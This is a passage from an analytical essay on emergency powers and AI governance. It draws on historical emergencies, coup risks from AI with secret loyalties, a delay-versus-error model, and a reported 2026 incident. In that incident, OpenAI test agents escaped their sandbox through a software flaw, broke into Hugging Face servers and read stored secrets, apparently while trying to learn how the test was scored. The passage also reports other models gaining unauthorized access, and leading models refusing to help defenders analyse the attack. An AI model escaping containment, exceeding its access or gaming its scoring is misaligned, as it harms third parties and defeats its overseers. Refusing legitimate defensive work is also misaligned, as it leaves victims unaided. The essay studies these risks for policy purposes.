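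But the scores measure the powers that constitutions grant, not how governments use them. Bjørnskov and Voigt found the same pattern whether or not a government declared an emergency, and powers that were never used can hardly have caused deaths. Countries with such constitutions may differ in some other way that raises death tolls, such as having more corrupt officials. One estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that where a government can declare an emergency very easily, 15 percent of the people affected by disasters such as floods and earthquakes die. Floods often affect hundreds of thousands of people and kill a few hundred.

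The study also doesn't show whether governments keep the powers, and Bjørnskov and Voigt leave open how many years countries take to return to normal.

Most emergency declarations follow constitutional rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies, as did governments that needed the consent of a second legislative chamber, perhaps because they had an additional requirement to meet. This suggests a risk for designs like Ackerman's, which require more and more votes, because a government that expects to lose a vote may ignore it.

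### The ratchet effect and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a war or depression, he argued, the public demands government action. Officials take on new tasks and tend to choose methods that hide the cost, such as conscripting soldiers instead of paying them a market wage. When the crisis ends, the government shrinks, but it remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. New agencies and court precedents survive, and people have become used to a government that does more.

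Higgs cared more about the government's authority than about its budget, and the history of one wartime law shows why. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control dealings with hostile countries. President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the banks, although the United States was at peace. In 1977 Congress moved the peacetime powers into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and in 2025 President Trump used that law to impose tariffs on most of the world.

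Critics reply that governments also grow for other reasons. Richer and older populations want more spending on health and pensions. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. Some expansions also reverse. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent by 1948. Taxes fell much less. In 1948 they still took more than twice the share of output they had in 1940, so the government kept much of its new ability to raise money.

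Higgs's history has a further problem as evidence of entrenchment. Americans could have voted out the politicians who kept the new taxes, and mostly they didn't. Voters can still take back a power that lasts because they accept it, even if keeping it may be unwise.

### The American emergencies that stayed

By 1973 the United States had been in a state of emergency for forty years, and few people had noticed. A Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in effect, including Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, according to Little, a writer for the History Channel's website. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was also supposed to keep future emergencies from lasting so long.

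The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes how the National Emergencies Act works. The president sends Congress a proclamation and names the laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner. The act does not define an emergency or list the resulting powers, which are scattered through other statutes. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one of the more obscure powers, which allows rules about dumping garbage at sea to be waived.

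The act did not make emergencies rare. About fifty are probably in force now, and the number keeps changing. In August, President Trump declared another one over the electricity grid (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026)). He had also declared one over the grid in 2020, but it seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*, the new order forbids buying or installing foreign equipment that an enemy could use to sabotage the grid.

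The figures on how long emergencies last are less alarming. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 55 emergencies that presidents declared between 1979 and mid-2015. By June 2026, 31 had ended or lapsed and 24 were still in force. Some of the 31 ended only because a president replaced them with a similar emergency. Others, such as the one over apartheid in South Africa, ended because the reason for them had gone. The oldest one still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

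Most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners, so few American voters have a reason to demand an end to them. The emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after September 11 also lets the president mobilize troops. In September, Trump extended it for a 25th year (Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). A companion order on terrorist financing has also survived, though nobody decided that it should be permanent. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, explained that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

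Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down this kind of procedure in an immigration case, and Congress then changed the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and his opponents lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Joe Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. Of the first 65 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, Congress ended only the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023, with Biden's signature.

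Courts have limited some of the powers without ending the emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The Court did not decide whether there was a real emergency. Trump ended the tariffs by executive order the same day, then turned to a different trade law. He had also threatened tariffs under the emergency over Iran, and ten days after the ruling he renewed that emergency for another year.

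In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Emergency declarations have recently become more frequent, which is consistent with his warning. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, whereas Trump had already declared eight in his second term by the time of WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to use its present opportunity to begin limiting these powers, though it would probably have to override a veto to do so.

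### Weimar Germany and India

Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution is the standard example of an emergency power that destroyed a democracy, but German presidents had used it for over a decade before that happened. During the crisis of 1923, President Friedrich Ebert gave executive power over the whole country to a general, Hans von Seeckt. Seeckt disliked the republic, yet he handed the power back early in 1924, and several fairly stable years followed.

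From 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg used Article 48 of Germany's constitution to govern without parliament. That July, parliament voted, as the constitution allowed, to cancel a decree containing the government's budget. Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. In 1932, parliament passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. After a fire in the parliament building in February 1933, he signed a decree suspending basic rights until further notice. Hitler's government used it to arrest opponents, and it remained in force until the regime fell in 1945.

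The selection problem applies here too. By July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so parliament would have had no majority to defend the republic even without Article 48. But three years of decrees had accustomed Germans to life without a working parliament, and the power to suspend rights already existed when Hitler took office.

In 1975, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought a state of emergency largely to protect her own position. On 12 June a court had found her guilty of breaking election law, which threatened her seat in parliament. Two weeks later the president declared an emergency on her advice, citing internal disturbance. Her government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people without trial. The Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention, and parliament postponed the election.

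In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called India's postponed election, perhaps because she thought she would win. She lost, and the emergency ended that March. Her successors then changed the constitution so that only war, external aggression or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency. They also required a two-thirds vote in parliament within a month and another every six months.

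So a very powerful leader with bad motives gave up her power, which counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment claim. But this depended on her choosing to hold a vote and on officials and soldiers accepting the result. The stricter rules also did not end exceptional government in India. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government used emergency measures in 2018 and 2019 to help remove the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. It also describes a stream of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

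### Michigan and Pennsylvania

When the pandemic began, Michigan had a 1976 emergency law that required the legislature's approval after 28 days and a 1945 law that had no time limit. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency at the end of April 2020, Governor Whitmer continued it under the 1945 law. In October the state's supreme court ruled that the 1976 law no longer gave her any authority and, by four votes to three, that the 1945 law was unconstitutional. Her health department then reissued many of the restrictions under a public health law. The next year the legislature repealed the 1945 law through a citizens' petition, which she could not veto.

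In Pennsylvania, the legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state's supreme court held that he could veto the resolution. Legislators then took the question to voters, and in May 2021 a narrow majority amended the state constitution. An emergency declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's signature. It ended Wolf's emergency within weeks of the vote. Pennsylvania needed a constitutional amendment to establish the rule that Delaware's governor rejected in September.

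### Why some powers ended

| Emergency power | Who could end it against the holder's wishes | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1923 | The president who had delegated it | A few months |
| Germany, 1933 | Nobody in practice | Twelve years, until military defeat |
| India, 1975 | Voters, once there was an election | Twenty-one months |
| United States, after September 11 | Congress, if two-thirds of each house overrode a veto | More than 25 years so far |
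| Michigan, 2020 | The state supreme court | About seven months |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | The legislature, after voters changed the constitution | Fifteen months |

In the cases where emergency powers ended within two years, someone else could overrule the person who held them, and officials obeyed that decision. Time limits alone did much less to end them. American national emergencies expire after a year, for example, but the president, who holds the powers, can renew them by issuing a brief notice.

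How long emergency powers lasted also depended on who bore the burden. Pandemic orders closed shops in every town, so governors faced organized opposition within weeks. Sanctions on foreign officials inconvenience almost no voters and have lasted for decades. Emergency controls on AI laboratories and chips would probably be more like the sanctions. They would directly affect only a few companies, and the danger would have no obvious end, so a president could renew them every year without much protest.

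These are only a few cases, and better-run democracies tend to have both stronger courts and more law-abiding leaders, so it is hard to tell which of the two ended the emergency. Still, the cases give little support to the claim that emergency authority always entrenches itself. Governments often keep some emergency powers afterward, as Higgs would expect, but they much more rarely end up with rulers who cannot be removed.

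### Rulers who need no one's help

Every ruler in these cases needed other people to carry out orders. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He fled after four days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it after about six hours.

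Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. They think the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that even an established democracy would be at risk. They describe three dangers:

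- Loyalty to one leader: Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only the person at the top, nobody would be left to refuse.
- Secret loyalties: Someone who helps build an AI system could train it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
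- Exclusive access: A few senior people could have sole use of the most capable systems and employ them to plan a seizure of power that no one else could match.

A state of emergency could create the conditions for a coup without anyone intending one at first. Suppose a government takes over the leading AI project because survival is at stake. To protect the technology from spies, it lets only a few officials use the best systems. To save time, it puts those systems to work in the army, the police and the ministries. Two years later, the legislature votes to end the emergency. In 1977 such a vote would have worked because civil servants and soldiers would have acted on it. If AI systems the president controls do most of their work, the president can ignore the vote.

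Parts of this story are open to doubt. No army could soon replace most of its soldiers with machines. Building enough of them would require factories and take years, and people would notice during that time. Human refusal is also an unreliable check. German officials mostly obeyed Hitler, and Turkish officials carried out Erdoğan's purge. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than an officer who is afraid to disobey.

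But whoever trains the system decides whether it will refuse, and an emergency gives them an excuse to remove the refusals. A ruler also might not need a robot army, since AI that could monitor every official's messages for signs of disloyalty, or do the work of the ministries during a strike, would have helped Kapp a great deal. The mechanism is plausible, but there is no historical evidence for it because no ruler has yet had such systems.

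### Restoring the power to refuse

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards to put other people back into the chain of command. AI projects should make and enforce rules against misuse, including by their own leaders, and have their systems audited for secret loyalties. They should also share their most capable systems with several groups rather than only a few insiders. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

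Buying from several providers would make it harder for one person to subvert all of an army's AI systems at once. If one company's systems had a secret loyalty, a rival's might detect or resist it. But a president could still order every provider to make its systems stop refusing orders, so buying from several providers also requires a law that forbids this and someone able to enforce it.

Audits are also technically limited, because inspectors can test a system only in the situations they think of, and a loyalty that affects its behavior only during a coup might never appear in a test. Sharing access is risky because each additional group could misuse a dangerous system or let it leak. Letting a legislature's own experts use the system under supervision, without giving them a copy, would reduce this risk.

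These safeguards slow things down, so officials will be tempted to drop them first in an emergency. They would be most useful if they were in place before anyone declared an emergency and if the declaration could not suspend them. India, for example, now protects the right to life even in a national emergency.

### One AI project or several?

Aschenbrenner's Project would put the most advanced American AI under one authority. Its supporters argue that a single project would not have to race against American competitors, so it could pause to work on safety. It could also concentrate its guards and security engineers on a few sites. They add that Congress could oversee one organization more easily than half a dozen secretive companies, and that a government project, unlike a private laboratory, would answer to elected officials.

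Opponents answer that a single project would have no domestic rival able to notice what it was doing or resist it. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration of power between AI projects and within a leading project as separate risks, and a national project could easily increase both. The head of state, who already commands the army, would also control the most capable AI. Oversight might be weak, because only a few legislators would have clearance and they would depend on the project's own staff to explain it. The project might not slow down either, because it would still be racing China.

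Having several projects does not remove the danger, because each of them has leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose that p is the chance that a project's leaders attempt it and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If there are n projects and they act independently, the chance of at least one successful seizure is

1 − (1 − ps)^n.

If p is 5 percent, a value invented for illustration, a single project that succeeds 80 percent of the time gives a total risk of 4 percent. With five projects, the total falls to about 2.5 percent if rivals cut each project's chance of success to 10 percent, but rises to about 4.9 percent if they cut it only to 20 percent. So dispersal helps only if the projects can check one another effectively.

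Several competing AI projects may not coexist for long. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a company a few months ahead could use its lead to pull far ahead, leaving only one leading project without any government having chosen that outcome. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) also describes private groups building their own AI-controlled armed forces, which requires no state project. Elected leaders could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, and they could buy that AI from five competing companies as easily as from one.

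Defenders of a single project can fairly object that critics compare it with an ideal form of competition that may not last. But this objection supports public control of AI companies more than merging them. A government could keep the companies separate while inspecting them, limiting how far any of them may pull ahead, and requiring each to give outsiders access. A merger would be much harder to reverse than these controls, and it would remove the rivals before anyone knew whether the oversight worked. On present evidence, the case for a single project is weaker, although a discovery that made competition immediately dangerous could change that.

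Planners who care only about preventing an AI takeover still have a reason to worry about human coups. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in an online discussion that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have other people keep it under control at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would have made it easier for the AI to take over.

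## Whether speed is worth the errors it brings

Audits, votes and court hearings take time, and planners fear that a catastrophe could come first. Critics reply that people in a hurry make more mistakes, some of them permanent. Whether delay or haste does more harm depends on how dangerous each year of waiting is and how much waiting improves the decision.

### A model of delay and error

A small model makes the comparison clearer. Its numbers are illustrations and come from no study.

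Suppose a government that acts now has a 60 percent chance of choosing a measure that works. If it deliberates for two years, the chance rises to 80 percent, provided no catastrophe happens first. Let h be the chance of a catastrophe in each year of waiting. The chance of getting through both years is (1 − h)², so waiting is better while

0.8 × (1 − h)² > 0.6.

The two sides are equal when h is about 13 percent a year.

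People can often put mistakes right later. If they can correct half of them, acting now succeeds in the end 80 percent of the time, because half of the failures turn into successes. Acting after two years succeeds 90 percent of the time. Waiting is then better while

0.9 × (1 − h)² > 0.8,

and the break-even hazard falls to about 6 percent a year.

| Share of errors people can later correct | Success if the government acts now | Success after two years without a catastrophe | Break-even hazard per year |
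|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | About 13% |
| Half | 80% | 90% | About 6% |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 98% | About 1% |

A smaller danger is enough to justify acting quickly if the measure can be reversed. Halting one training run for a month needs less justification than setting up a permanent world authority, even if both are equally likely to be mistakes.

The timing of the danger matters as much as its size. The highest estimate that Sanders attributed to Hinton was a 20 percent chance of extinction within a few decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, that risk is about 0.7 percent a year, below every break-even figure in the table. If the whole 20 percent fell in the next two years, the risk would be about 10.6 percent a year. The government should then act at once if it could correct half of its errors, but should still deliberate if it could correct none.

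These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that a successful measure ends the danger immediately. If it only halved the hazard during the two years, acting early would gain less, and the first break-even figure would rise from 13 to about 24 percent. Acting early would be even less worthwhile if the measure increased the danger, as a national race to superintelligence might.

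The model also treats the hazard, h, as known and constant. In reality, a government that waits may learn that the danger is larger or smaller than it thought and can stop deliberating early, though it may also learn this too late. If the hazard is low now but rising, the least risky time to deliberate is now. Two years of debate may also raise the chance of success by less than twenty percentage points, and could even lower it if lobbying makes the decision worse. If the chance rose only from 60 to 65 percent, the break-even hazard for irreversible measures would be about 4 percent.

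Planners could fairly object that the model assumes a mistaken measure is as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a botched law is much better than extinction should act sooner than these figures suggest. But a mistake that leaves a tyrant in permanent control of superintelligence might be nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

### Crises and grand schemes

History offers some evidence on how governments decide when they think there is no time. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* examined failed state planning, thought that emergencies encourage disastrous schemes. In a passage quoted in the blog post *High Modernism*, he wrote that the authoritarian states able to force such schemes through typically arose from war, revolution, depression and struggles for national liberation. Emergencies help leaders seize exceptional powers and often discredit the previous government and anyone who defends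 its methods.

Wartime planning can also become a model for peacetime. Scott traced much of the planners' confidence to mobilization during the First World War, especially in Germany. According to *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of his book, Lenin based a planned economy on what he thought he knew of the German war economy.

Scott chose his cases because they had failed, so they can't show how often emergency plans fail. One of the worst, China's Great Leap Forward, also began in peacetime, nine years after the revolution. It fits his theory only in that war and revolution had produced a government nobody could restrain. Scott added that where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, the same ambitions could lead to useful reform. His evidence therefore counts most against AI plans that would avoid this negotiation, such as a secret national project.

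### The race against a German bomb

In 1942 American physicists had good reason to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, they should be able to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about their progress. That month, Hitler decided against a crash program because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

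Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, accept that the American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. It is harder to defend what happened as the evidence changed. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there were definite reasons for doubt. In November 1944, investigators who had followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because its purpose had disappeared, but his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear program.

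Groves's reasoning in January 1944 was defensible. Failing to find a secret project does not prove that there isn't one, and a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small doubt seemed to justify continuing. By 1945 almost none of that doubt remained. Many planners reason about superintelligence in the same way, but such reasoning can justify almost anything for as long as some doubt remains.

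Continuing may have been justified, since the war against Japan was still going on and historians disagree about how much the bomb shortened it. But many of the scientists had joined for a different reason, and very few people could debate the new one because the public knew nothing about the project. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

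Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Manhattan Project made nuclear weapons arrive sooner and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal, which helped it build its own bomb earlier. If they are right, then in the model's terms the project added a hazard as well as ending one.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. Many Americans became convinced their country had fallen behind in missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, concedes that official intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It attributes the crisis to the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight, which influenced the analysts as well as politicians and the public.

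One estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In early 1960, a small group of analysts looked for the launch sites and could find only one in operation. American intelligence agencies later made a "sharp downward revision" in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Even that may have been too high. Belfield and Ruhl cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser to the government, who recalled a figure of four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones.

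The head of Air Force intelligence rejected the new estimate. He thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force operated America's own intercontinental missiles, so it stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a stake in the answer too. Better information settled the matter. An essay from the CIA (1975) credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs with giving the United States the knowledge it had lacked until late 1961.

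Belfield and Ruhl blame the missile gap for hastening the arrival of intercontinental missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The United States kept building missiles after the error was corrected, and had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By then the Soviet force was also growing quickly, so it is hard to say how many Minuteman missiles a calmer government would have built.

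Alarm can therefore inflate h, the number that the case for haste depends on. But intelligence agencies also underestimate threats. In 1961, the analysts who cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles also concluded that the Soviet Union wanted more medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe, than they had thought.

It will be harder to tell who is ahead in AI than it was in earlier arms races, when governments could count battleships, missiles or bombs, as CEPA, a research institute in Washington, notes. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so tempt its rivals to pursue something impossible.

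They also thought that talk of an "AI gap" with China was overblown, because the United States and its allies dominated the supply of chips and the most influential research. That view dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about the race today. They also acknowledge that some sprints are justified. In both of the imagined races, the mistaken belief lasted long enough to affect which weapons the United States built, though two cases do not show that most races are imaginary.

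### Operation Warp Speed

The best recent evidence for emergency command is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, which the federal government announced on 15 May 2020. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the program's goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion. Regulators authorized two vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both were about 95 percent effective in trials, and no new vaccine had ever reached Americans so quickly.

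The program saved much of this time without cutting the main safety tests. Companies normally finish one stage of development before they pay for the next, partly because the later stages are expensive and the vaccine may fail. Warp Speed took on some of that financial risk. Companies began large-scale manufacturing during trials, combined or overlapped some trial phases, and sometimes ran animal studies alongside human ones. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would have paid for useless doses, but the public would not have received them. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small number of people before a large trial. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* quotes Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientist, who said his team had worked out which parts of the process they could speed up and which they shouldn't.

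Vaccine development is a problem for the simple model in which a government gives up accuracy whenever it saves time. Some of the usual delay protects patients, but some only protects a company's money, and governments can pay to avoid that second kind.

Central command also helped. Each vaccine had a manager who could make decisions and release money quickly. *Maintaining Warp Speed*, an article on the program's lessons, found that vaccine developers preferred this to the government's earlier, fragmented system. The article counts it as a weakness that the program was temporary and dealt only with COVID-19, but anyone worried about emergency powers would consider both limits strengths.

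Warp Speed was less successful at manufacturing. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury, a trade publication, says was about ten times too high. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million. It is also unclear how much the program sped up the first vaccine, since Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had started work before Warp Speed existed. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine. That gave Pfizer a strong incentive to move quickly, but it might have done so anyway.

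### Why Warp Speed went better

Operation Warp Speed responded to a measurable danger, with hospitals counting Covid deaths every day, whereas Compton and the believers in the missile gap were guessing about a rival's secret weapons programs.

It also had a measurable test of success. Researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then compared how many in each group became infected. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said a vaccine must be at least 50 percent effective, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022), and a monitoring board examined the data at points fixed in advance. Government researchers used harmonized trial rules so they could compare competing vaccines, as *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes.

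Officials did not need to know in advance which vaccine would work. They had planned to support two vaccines on each of four technologies, and announced support for six vaccines on three. Two of these technologies were fast but had never produced a licensed vaccine, while the third was slower and proven. If each of the six had a one in three chance of succeeding in time, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

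1 − (2/3)^6 ≈ 91%.

The vaccines' actual chances of success were not fully independent, because two vaccines using the same technology could fail for the same reason, so officials wanted several technologies. Their approach partly answers the knowledge problem, since they could use the trials to find out which vaccines worked.

Finally, someone outside the program could say no. In autumn 2020, the FDA wanted companies to follow trial participants for about two months after the last dose. The White House blocked the guidance, arguing that the requirement had "no clinical or medical reason" (WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*). The FDA published the standard anyway, in a briefing for its outside advisers. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reports that the White House approved the guidance shortly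 afterward.

The FDA had been less careful earlier in the pandemic. It was in a hurry both times, but the Post notes that the agency's new standard for vaccines was far stricter than the one it had used for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA withdrew the drug's emergency authorization in June 2020, after concluding that it was unlikely to work.

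The Manhattan Project had some of these advantages too. Its goal was clear, and it pursued a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time because either might have failed. It built both within about three years. But nobody outside the project had the knowledge and authority to ask whether its original purpose still applied. Clear goals and competing attempts help a government reach its target, but it needs outside checks to notice when the target has become the wrong one. This generalizes from only two programs, though the missile gap also fits.

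### Do the AI plans share these features?

Most designed endgames cannot be tested the way a vaccine is tested in a trial, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. MIRI's proposed halt does set limits that inspectors can measure, but confirming that countries were obeying the treaty would not show that they were safe.

The competing attempts used in vaccine development are even harder to copy for advanced AI. When a vaccine fails in a trial, the volunteers go unprotected and the company tries something else. A failed attempt at superintelligence might kill everyone, so each additional attempt adds to the danger. If six projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26 percent. Nobody could run several pivotal acts or world authorities side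 by side to see which worked best, either.

The plans differ most in their outside checks. A pivotal act would have none, and secrecy would weaken the checks on Aschenbrenner's Project. The law that Amodei proposed in November comes closest to giving someone the power to refuse approval, as the FDA can.

Warp Speed is a better model for developing safety tools than for building superintelligence or governing the world. A government could pay several teams to develop devices that show what a cluster of chips is computing, promise to buy the ones that work, and hire outsiders to try to defeat them. It could do the same for tests that detect deception in AI systems. A failed device would waste only money if someone caught the failure before governments relied on it. The work could continue while legislatures debated what to do with the results, shortening the time between a decision and its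 enforcement. But such a program would not stop anyone from training a dangerous system in the meantime, and a planner who thought the hazard was already above 13 percent a year would still want an immediate halt.

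## Three AI measures put to the tests

A halt can take different forms. An official might switch off one company's agents for a few days. Congress might stop companies from training advanced models until a new regulator is ready. Or governments might ban all superintelligence projects except a single one of their own. These measures differ in how fast someone has to decide, how many people they bind and how hard they are to undo, so the same danger might justify one of them but not another.

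The moral and constitutional tests suggest four questions to ask about each:

- Does the evidence support the particular threat that the measure addresses?
- Have people tried less drastic measures, and did those fail?
- Who declares that the measure is needed, who carries it out and who can end it?
- If the measure turns out to be a mistake, can people put it right?

### The July attack on Hugging Face

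The best evidence for a power to cut off AI systems during an incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards.

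OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research group that later reviewed the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

There had been warnings. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in ways the company had not expected. The timeline below combines that report with dates from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

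| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use Artifactory to communicate with one another |
| Early July | Agents compromise Artifactory, which leads to an outage |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, at 02:28 UTC. By 04:01 the agents are running commands with full control of an outside test machine |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
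| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI, unaware of its own part, contacts the company about it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on Artifactory and begins revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realizes that its own agents were the attackers |
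| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out, they found a recently disclosed flaw in a machine underlying their test environment.

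Most of this information comes from the two companies. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the warnings in May and the week OpenAI took to recognize its own agents.

### Who could have stopped it?

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own machines about two days after they got in. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but didn't know it had a reason to. No federal law specifically authorized officials to order a company to switch off a model, and until 20 July they would not have known which company to contact.

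A power to cut off AI systems would not, by itself, have protected Hugging Face. An order on 16 July, when the public first heard of the attack, would have come three days after Hugging Face had dealt with it. The order might still have helped at OpenAI, where the agents were continuing to find weaknesses.

The lack of knowledge mattered more than the lack of authority. Katie Moussouris, a security executive quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), said laboratories and government evaluators needed to be able to contain and monitor such systems and tell the affected parties, but that no such ability existed. Lawmakers could require companies to keep records of what their agents do, report an escape within hours and practice shutting systems down. Without these requirements, an official with an emergency switch would seldom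 know when to use it.

The defense of Hugging Face also shows how a shutdown order could backfire. The company wanted AI to help analyze the attack, but leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and kept the attackers' data on its own systems. If an official had ordered a general shutdown of American AI services, other victims might have lost their defenses. The order would also have missed any attacker running a model like GLM-5.2 privately. Matt Suiche, an engineer quoted in the same article, said such breaches were possible with technology available well beyond the leading laboratories.

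### A power to cut off AI systems

The evidence for this threat is very strong because the attack happened, and it was not the only one. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and that a Meta model had hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. These incidents justify stopping agents that break into computers, but not giving anyone control over AI research in general.

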